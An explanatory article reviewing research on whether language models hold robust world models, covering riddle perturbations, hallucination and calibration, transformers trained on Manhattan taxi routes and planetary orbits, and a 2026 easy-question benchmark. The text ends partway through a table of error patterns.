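# How robust language models' understanding of the world is compared with people's, and why models answer beyond what they know

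## What robust understanding and knowing one's limits mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. To judge how far people can rely on a model, researchers ask whether its knowledge of the world is robust, meaning that it still produces right answers when the wording or the situation changes. They also ask whether it refrains from answering when it lacks the answer. Success on hard problems doesn't settle either question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but shows current models failing to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam.

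Riddles give a simple example of knowledge that fails when the question changes. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday comes one night after Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote thirty pairs like this one and asked each of nine models every question ten times. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the versions without a trick. All nine did worse on the versions without a trick, and in 90.8% of their errors on those versions, they gave a clever reading where a literal one would do.

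The other kind of failure occurs without any trick. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values (about 600 billion in DeepSeek-V3). Software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a task called next-token prediction. At first these probabilities are useless. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the values slightly so that the token that actually came next would have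 received a higher probability. Repeating this over a very large body of text is called pretraining.

The network learns whatever regularities improve its predictions, without anyone telling it what grammar or a capital city is. To write, it selects a token according to the probabilities it predicts, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

How reliably a model completes a fact depends on how often the training text repeats it. After "The capital of France is", the model puts almost all the probability on one word because the training text contains so many similar sentences. After a little-known person's name and "was born on", the model has learned from many biographies that a date should follow. But if this person's date never appeared in the text, the model has no basis for favouring one day over another, so it spreads the probability across the calendar and picks a day. Kalai, Nachum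 and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this pressure to guess exists even when the training text contains no errors and includes many sentences admitting ignorance.

Post-training then turns the pretrained network into an assistant. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good replies to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training can substantially reduce invented answers, but what the model learns depends on which answers score well. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. Fascendini and colleagues collected all the models' answers with this mode off, so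 their figures describe models replying almost immediately.

### World models: present, in use, dependable

When people say that a model understands something, they often mean that it has a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is structured, which the system uses to predict or act. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes that the term has had no agreed definition and that the evidence on whether networks learn world models is mixed. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition that experimenters can test.

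Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, and a network turns the image into commands for the motors. Partway through the calculation the network holds a long list of numbers, its activations. Suppose that a simple function applied to those activations gives the robot's position on a floor plan. Then the network contains a model of the room. In symbols, write α for the camera, f₁ for the first part of the network, g for the simple function that reads the activations, and φ for the rule that takes the real room to the floor plan. The condition is

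φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

or in words: going from the room through the camera and half the network, and then reading off the position, gives the same result as drawing the floor plan directly. In practice researchers accept a good approximation.

The function g must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the position by itself, and its success would not be evidence about the network. Li and colleagues add two further checks. The first is whether an equally simple function could read the position straight off the camera image. If so, the network has not learned the model, because the data already contained it. The second is whether the network's task is to report the position. If so, finding the position inside the network is unsurprising.

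A network can represent the structure without using that representation, because the information can be in one set of activations while the output depends on another. An experimenter can test for use by changing the representation and observing the output. Alec Radford and colleagues did this in 2017 with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, but only for the tone of its output, as the neuron does not determine which character comes next.

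A network can also use its world model unreliably, applying it in familiar conditions but falling back on something cruder elsewhere. Li and colleagues call a model that works only for some states of the world "local", and suspect that general-purpose systems can't have anything better. Networks that play the board game Othello are a known mixed case, because researchers can read the position of the pieces from the activations, but the same networks also rely on brittle rules of thumb. A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes raises the same doubt about reliability when a detour forces it off the usual streets.

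These distinctions limit what test scores can show. A program that looks up every possible sequence of tic-tac-toe moves in a table would predict the board perfectly, but Li and colleagues would not call that a model of the game. Conversely, a network that answers an altered question wrongly may still have a representation of the subject and use it only sometimes, or not at all.

### Altered questions and thin evidence

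A perturbation is a change to a question or situation after which a system that understands it should still answer correctly. Some perturbations, such as rewording, keep the right answer the same. Others change the answer but require the same kind of reasoning. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested the second kind by editing the numbers and constraints in 25 classic puzzles to make 149 altered versions. Models released between October 2024 and May 2025 were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often because they repeated the well-known solution to the original puzzle.

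A perturbed question is a fair test only if the intended answer is the only sensible one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote a puzzle whenever a model found an answer they had not intended but could not fault. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but found that some items allowed another and changed their scoring to accept it. This raised the human score on the real riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%.

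Testing a model only once on each task also hides inconsistency. Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves on at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves on all k. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 99.99% but its pass^4 is only about 66%. Pass^k is the relevant measure for unattended work.

Training coverage means the facts and situations for which the training data gave the model enough evidence to answer correctly. Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for saying that its training covers it and that the model can produce the answer when asked. An input is out of distribution when its content or statistics are unlike those of the training data. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. An addition problem with numbers that nobody has ever added may be new to the model but still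 easy, because the training data covers the rule well. A request for an obscure person's birthday resembles many other requests, but the training data may not include that birthday. In the Monday cowboy example, nearly every word is familiar, but the small part that decides the answer is not.

### Wrong answers, no answers and confidence

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated as fact, not a disturbance of perception as the word suggests. It can contradict the outside world, like the birthdays, or the question itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes how some researchers use the narrower term confabulation for answers that are given without enough knowledge to support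 them and tend to change from one attempt to the next. The birthdays fit that description because the model gave a different one in each of three attempts. A popular misconception that a model repeats word for word every time is just as false, but it isn't a confabulation in this sense.

Abstention means declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or asking for missing information. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked where the user had come across it. But abstention is useful only when it is selective, since a program that always replies "I don't know" is useless even though it never states a falsehood.

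The choice of denominator matters when reporting wrong answers. The error rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions. The AA-Omniscience benchmark uses the AA hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly. On 100 questions, a model that gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30 has an error rate of 10% and an AA hallucination rate of 25%. A model that gets 90 right and 9 wrong and abstains on one has an error rate of 9% and an AA hallucination rate of 90%. The second model is wrong less often overall, but it abstains on only one of the 10 questions it doesn't answer correctly.

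Calibration means that stated or implied confidence matches accuracy, so 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. A model's confidence may come from its own words or from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. The table sorts thirty invented answers by confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 points too confident |
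| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | none |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points too cautious |

In the top row, the model's confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 60%. Ten answers are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a calibrated system with independent answers would get six or fewer right out of ten only about 1.3% of the time. Pooling the rows would hide this miscalibration. Over all thirty answers, average confidence is 67% and average accuracy is 63%, but these are close only because overconfidence in one row offsets underconfidence in another. Researchers therefore usually average the size of the gaps in each row, which here gives about 17 points.

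Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A system that gave every day of the year a 1 in 365 probability of being someone's birthday would be calibrated but have no idea of the date. Calibration also does not prevent hallucination. Pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated, according to Kalai and colleagues, but a model that picks one of those 365 days and prints it without the probability does not show the reader how uncertain the answer is.

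### Conditions for a fair comparison with people

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how much of that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to machines. On a test of reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs, a pretrained model may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Marking this as a plain failure would mistake a problem with the format for a lack of ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that a high score does not establish competence either, if a shallow shortcut could have produced it.

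People and models should therefore face the same task under similar conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a case in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. Andrew Lampinen repeated the work with a few examples in the models' prompts, to make their preparation more like the people's.

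The human score also has to be measured. The 100 adults whom Fascendini and colleagues tested got only 80.5% of the trick-free items, such as the Monday cowboy, and 50.5% of the real riddles. The standard for a model is therefore the rate at which people succeed, not perfection. By that standard, the riddle results are more even than they first look. Averaged over both kinds of item, people scored 65.8% and the models 67.9%, with people doing better on the trick-free items and the models on the real riddles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 91% overall. Since half the items had no trick, it must have got at least about 82% of those right, which is close to the human rate. Most of the other models still fell short of people on those items.

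Even this comparison is imperfect. The participants had no time limit, while the models answered without thinking mode, which probably favours the people on the altered riddles. The models have the advantage on the original riddles, because the experimenters excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles that were very likely in their training data. The participants also came to a Princeton laboratory for course credit or ten dollars, so they are not representative of people in general.

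### Separate faults, sometimes with one source

Failing a perturbation and answering without knowledge are different faults. The Monday cowboy riddle contains everything needed to explain it, and the model has to use that information. The birthday question contains nothing from which anyone could work out the date, so the model should abstain. More careful reasoning may help the model solve the riddle but can't produce a stranger's date of birth, which a web search may find. The search won't help with the riddle. A system could conceivably handle every altered riddle and still make up birthdays, or admit every missing fact and still give the horse as the answer to the cowboy riddle.

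Both failures can still come from thin training coverage that the model does not detect. The form of the question is familiar but its particular content is not, and the model supplies what usually goes with the form. There is some direct evidence of this for the riddles. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Where a model had memorised a riddle, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher, and its odds of solving the trick-free twin were 24% lower. This is a correlation, but it is hard to see why memorising a riddle would hurt performance on its twin unless the stored answer interferes. For facts, Kalai and colleagues prove under simplified assumptions that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

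Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that their result is not a failure, since nearly every question phrased like a riddle on the internet does have a trick, and expecting one is statistically sound. They reply that, whatever one calls it, the models are not checking whether this particular question has a trick. The reply seems right, but the objection also helps to explain the error, because expecting a trick usually works but produces wrong answers when a question has none and nothing signals that it is unusual.

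Thin coverage does not explain every error. The miscounted Ds are a counterexample, because the prompt contains every fact needed about the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute such counting errors to a poor fit between the model and the task.

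## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

A street map is an exact standard for judging a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan and tested whether the networks had recovered the map. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can draw on every earlier token when they predict the next one. Each ride in the training text consisted only of labels for its origin and destination, followed by a list of turns.

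### Three kinds of ride

The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride in the training data lists its origin and destination, then turns such as N, NE or W, then an end token. Vafa and colleagues generated three sets of rides and trained a separate network on each. The shortest-path set has 2.9 million rides that take the shortest route. The noisy set has 31 million rides that take the shortest route after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic. The random-walk set has 91 million rides that turn at random.

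All three networks did well by the usual measures. Given a new origin and destination, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. A simple function could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases.

However, choosing a legal next turn is weak evidence that the model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, columns are rarely full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Manhattan is similar because many intersections allow the same turns.

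### Two routes to the same corner

A better test checks turns further ahead. Suppose two taxis leave the same place for the same destination. One drives north and then east, the other drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner. Any route now open to one is open to the other, so a network with the right map should accept the same continuations after both histories. Vafa and colleagues call this compression, because the network has to reduce different histories to one position. They had the network write 30 continuations after one history. It passed for that pair of histories only if it gave every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other history.

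The distinction test compares two different corners. If corner A allows two moves north and corner B allows only one, the network should accept "north, north" at A and reject it at B. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two positions that really differ, some sequence is allowed at one but not the other.

The random-walk network was almost perfect at distinction but passed the compression test only half the time. When the researchers tested only one turn ahead, its compression score was 100%, so its failures appeared only on longer continuations. The shortest-path network scored 10% on compression and recognised 20% of the sequences that distinguish two corners. The noisy network scored 5% and 24% on the same two measures.

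### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that each network's routes implied. They generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and fed them to an algorithm that drew real streets and added a false one only when a route made a turn that the real map doesn't allow. The random-walk network's map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets.

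The researchers tested whether a few careless errors could spoil a drawing made from a sound map. They took correct routes and relabelled turns at random until about one in five routes was invalid, the same share as in the network's own output. The drawing made from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one made from the network's routes. They concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

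The detour test measured the practical consequences. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. They chose the replacement either at random or adversarially, by taking the legal turn the network ranked lowest. The destination could always still be reached. The table gives the share of rides that stayed valid.

| Network and type of detour | 0% of turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
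|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, adversarial | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* reported that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. That is a fair description of the two networks trained on shortest paths, which rarely finished a ride once one turn in ten was a detour, but it overstates the problem for the network trained on random walks, which performed well until detours made up most of the ride.

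The same contrast appeared in networks trained on the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, while one trained on randomly generated games scored 98%. With 10% adversarial detours, the network trained on championship games played 1% of games validly, and the one trained on random games played 99% validly. Keyon Vafa says in the MIT article that this is because random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games cover the full range of what the rules allow.

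### Opening the random-walk network

The map drawn from a network's routes may be bad because the network's internal map is bad, or because the internal map is good but the network represents its position on it wrongly. The routes alone can't show which explanation is right, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network.

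They began with the intersections. The network has 48 layers, or successive stages of calculation, each of which produces 1,600 activations for the current token. For every intersection, they averaged the activations at layer 18 over many visits and subtracted the overall average. They call the resulting pattern, which is specific to that intersection, its feature. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. For 99.6% of intersections, this reading was right at least 90% of the time.

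To test whether the model's map also includes streets, Beckmann and colleagues fitted eight simple functions, one for each compass direction, to predict from the activations which intersection the taxi would reach if it turned that way. They tested the functions at starting intersections left out of the fitting, so the functions couldn't have memorised the streets there. The functions picked the right intersection out of 4,516 candidates for 89.2% of legal moves, compared with 0.03% for functions fitted to shuffled answers.

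To test whether the network uses this map, the researchers edited its activations in a way they call teleportation. For example, a destination might be one move east of intersection A and one move north of intersection B. With the taxi at A, the researchers would subtract A's feature from the activations and add B's. If the network navigates by these features, it should then move north, even though the list of turns still leads to A. In 200 such trials, the network made the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers used the features of random intersections. This is good evidence that the network uses the map to choose its next move.

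The network also keeps a running record of its position. When the researchers erased the position information from earlier steps, they could read the current intersection correctly only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Removing the information about earlier turns made almost no difference.

To choose the legal turn that leads toward the destination, the network uses a representation of the destination's bearing, separate from its knowledge of which turns are legal. Beckmann and colleagues call this representation a goal compass. Half the bearings they read from it were within 18 degrees of the true bearing. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network's success rate in reaching destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

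### How the network loses its place

The network's errors come largely from the way it stores the map. It has only 1,600 activations at each layer for more than 4,500 intersections, and it packs nearly all the differences between them into 244 dimensions. The intersections' features therefore have to overlap, which is called superposition. When one intersection's feature is at full strength, the reading for the most similar intersection averages two-thirds of that strength. The overlap causes no errors while the correct signal is strong. When that signal weakens and other activity grows, the wrong intersection can produce the highest reading, and the network then favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection.

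Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features, so the network's most likely mistakes are often harmless. If it confuses two intersections where north and east are the only options, its next turn will still be legal. The record of recent positions can then correct the mistake.

The safeguard fails mostly when a ride has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. The signal for the current position is weaker when the destination is distant, and the competing activity grows as the ride gets longer. Training rarely combined the two conditions. A typical training ride started nine moves from its destination, while the pairs of intersections used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart. Positions at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides and 5.4% on rides between those pairs.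 Of the rides between those pairs that ended in an illegal turn, 57% did so at such positions.

This weakens the comparison with artificially corrupted routes. Vafa and colleagues spread the errors in those routes at random, but the network's real errors cluster in unfamiliar conditions and follow from mistaken positions. Their comparison could therefore rule out random slips, but not the possibility that the network has a good map and sometimes mistakes its position on it.

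Adversarial detours create the same conditions. A single forced turn doesn't disturb the position signal much, but each detour forces the model's lowest-ranked turn, which nearly always leads away from the destination. After many detours, the ride is long, improbable and still far from the destination.

The compression scores also need reinterpreting. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activations encoded the correct shared position after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test, so the failures arose later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 98% to 17%.

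### What strengthening the position signal repairs

If a weak position signal causes the errors, strengthening it should reduce them. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with 75% adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. (The 63.1% baseline is higher than the 51% in the 2024 study, which tested a smaller sample.) The edit provides evidence about the cause but isn't a practical fix, because the researchers had to track the taxi on the real map and supply its true position.

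That evidence is stronger for illegal turns than for detours. The edit eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns but only about a quarter of the failed detours. Some detours fail because the network ends the ride in the wrong place, which a better position signal may not prevent. A stronger or better-placed edit might also have eliminated more failures. It is well established that the network has a faithful map, but losing track of its position explains only part of its trouble with detours.

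The two studies differ partly in their definitions. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of a world model by output, so a network has recovered the map if it accepts every valid route and no invalid one. By that definition the random-walk network still fails, whatever its activations contain. Beckmann and colleagues ask what the network represents and whether it uses the representation. The output matters for deciding whether to let the network drive, but anyone trying to repair it needs to know that the map is already there, because more training on the streets would then be the wrong remedy.

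### Training data decides much of the outcome

Beckmann and colleagues didn't find a good map in the networks trained on shortest paths. When they applied the same tests to all three, these networks scored badly on the internal measures too.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
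| Legal moves whose next intersection could be read | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Rides completed with 75% adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The 12.7% is the share of intersections that pass a strict threshold, not the share of readings that were right. Comparing averages also works poorly on this network. In a separate experiment, it read the position correctly 53.9% of the time, while a fitted linear function did so 92.3% of the time. Yet edits based on the linear function moved the taxi successfully in only 20.5% of trials. The shortest-path network does contain information about position, but there is much less evidence that this information affects the routes it produces. It does have a working goal compass, which may be nearly enough when every ride heads straight for its destination.

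The networks differ in more than the kind of route they were trained on. The random-walk training set is far larger, and the shortest-path network is smaller than the other two, with 89 million adjustable values against 1.5 billion. The noisy network is more useful to compare with the random-walk network, because the two have the same design and size. It went through its rides five times and so processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion, but still learned a poor map. The amount of training therefore can't explain the gap between their maps, although the random-walk set does contain more distinct rides.

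A smaller experiment points the same way. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained networks on a million different four-by-four grids. A network trained on random walks predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on larger, five-by-five grids. By its eighth layer, it had turned the history of moves into a position and no longer needed the individual moves. A network trained to find shortest paths was perfect at its own task but solved only 3.6% of paths that ran from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the other. Further training on random walks improved its results, but it still depended on the list of moves at every layer. The two networks had different tasks as well as different data, so the experiment supports a role for exploration but doesn't separate its effect from that of the task.

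Changing the training task can also help, though perhaps not much with detours. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second objective to next-token prediction. The network also had to predict its own next activations from its current ones and the next token, which encourages it to condense the history of a ride into its current state. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a network trained this way on the random walks completed 78.5% of adversarial detours, compared with 77.5% for an equally small network with ordinary training. Both small networks did better than the larger random-walk network, but they went through the rides six times and it went through them once, so longer training may account for most of the difference. The added objective had a clearer effect on the internal map, raising the share of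 correctly read street connections from 81.9% to 94.8%.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The Manhattan experiment tests whether a network can navigate the world it was trained on. A stricter test is whether it can apply what it learned there to a new question. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose planetary motion because its history clearly illustrates the difference. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where planets would go. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also answered questions beyond planetary motion.

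The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, 20 billion tokens in all, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable values to predict the next positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

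F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to make this step. The predictions were poor. The researchers then ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which neither the distance nor the other mass appears. For comparison, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

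The network probably doesn't compute these strange formulas, since a search program will return some formula even for poor predictions. But a broader test supports the main finding. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended on the planets' true state, and the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

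Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to two design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring coordinates are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the geometry of space from scratch. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't compute gravity. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation, gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to past positions during training so that small errors would not build up into large ones.

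The other choice was how many past positions to give the network. With 100, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from the activations almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the force was more readable than the ellipse, at about 0.999. Liu and colleagues conclude that a long history leads to Kepler's method and a short one to Newton's. The network with the long history also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so ordinary training would favour Kepler's method.

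This reply explains the original failure better than it overturns it. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. For a short time step Δt, those equations give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The two positions supply everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The task is now close to asking for the force, so finding the force in the activations is less surprising than it would be in a network given a long history. The evidence also comes from reading activations, and no experiment like the teleportation edit shows that the network uses the force. Even if the force can be read from the activations, the network might not do well on the new tasks that the original network failed.

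### From small networks to large ones

These networks are useful because researchers can compare them with the true map or law, change the training data while keeping everything else the same, and inspect the activations. Such experiments can refute general claims. The orbits show that accurate next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a world model that works elsewhere, and the Manhattan random walks show that incoherent output doesn't prove that a network lacks a faithful map.

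However, we can infer almost nothing about large general models from the success rates. A network that has seen only lists of turns has no other source for correcting its picture of Manhattan. A general model has read street descriptions and physics textbooks, has gone through post-training, and may be able to reason in writing or consult a map. The Manhattan in these experiments is also much simpler than the world a general model deals with, because it has a fixed number of positions and every move has one definite result. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a network would need in more complex settings.

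Both groups led by Vafa also tried their ideas on general models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating. The researchers then ran a version of the compression test, in which they gave the model two lists of clues that left the same seatings possible, each followed by a further clue to accept or reject. GPT-4 treated the two lists alike in only 21% of cases, and the other models ranged from 8% to 53%. This resembles the taxi result, but the test measured only output, so it can't show whether a model lacked a representation or failed to use one it had.

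In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, together with ten values of the force in each. They asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was almost certainly in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. But five solar systems are a small sample, all three models are more than a year old, and the puzzle models are older still. Altering ordinary questions and asking them repeatedly gives more informative evidence about today's general models.

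## Easy questions, altered and repeated

School arithmetic was the best-known early material for this kind of test, because changing the names and numbers in a word problem doesn't change the method of solving it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting problems. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than the originals. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, lost less than a percentage point, while some small models lost several.

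Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With clauses like this, the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points. Even o1-preview, an early model that reasoned in writing before it answered, lost about 17. The error resembles the one in the riddles without a trick, since using the extra number would suit a typical school problem, where nearly every number belongs in the calculation.

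Newer models seem to have much less trouble with simple arithmetic. In 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test from easy questions that at least one recent model had got wrong, and only 3 of its 136 groups of questions were about general arithmetic. This is indirect evidence, because the number also depends on how many arithmetic questions they wrote in the first place.

### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

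That test is Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions for experts. The newer exam has 544 prompts, 316 with a picture and 228 with text only. They form families of four, each with an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic.

Kelly and colleagues began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed newly released models making elementary mistakes in logic, vision, arithmetic and counting, following restrictions, and answering questions with false premises (covered in a later section). They assembled 500 trial prompts from these and other sources. Because a single prompt often mixed several skills, they split the material into 23 narrow skills and wrote new seeds for each, so that a failure would point to one skill. The final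 exam covers 20 of these skills.

A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense or ordinary perception, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. The researchers also tested each candidate four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong. In May and June 2026, 321 seeds met all the conditions.

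In one published prompt, a model must name, in order, the colour of the third letter of each word in an image of a neon sign. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The model has to separate the words, find the third letter in each and identify its colour, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

### Right once and right every time

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 18 models, each of which answered every prompt six times without web search or the ability to run code. The simplest score, pass@1, is the average accuracy of a single attempt. The five best models scored between 96% and 98%, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%.

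The other scores use the distinction between pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (success in all k). Kelly and colleagues build on the version of pass^k that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to test customer-service agents. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are right, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

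where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Researchers then average each estimate over all the tasks. Suppose a model gets a prompt right in five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and every choice contains at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

The family version of pass^4 counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. By this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

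The 85.8% is easier to interpret when compared with what a model with a pass@1 of 97% would score if its errors followed different patterns.

| Pattern of errors at 97% accuracy | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Every answer has an independent 3% chance of being wrong | 0.97^16, about 61% |
| The model always fails 3% of prompts, scattered independently among families, and never fails the rest | 0.97^4, about 89% |
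| The model always fails every prompt in 3% of families and never fails elsewhere | 97% |
| Observed average of the five best models | 85.8% |

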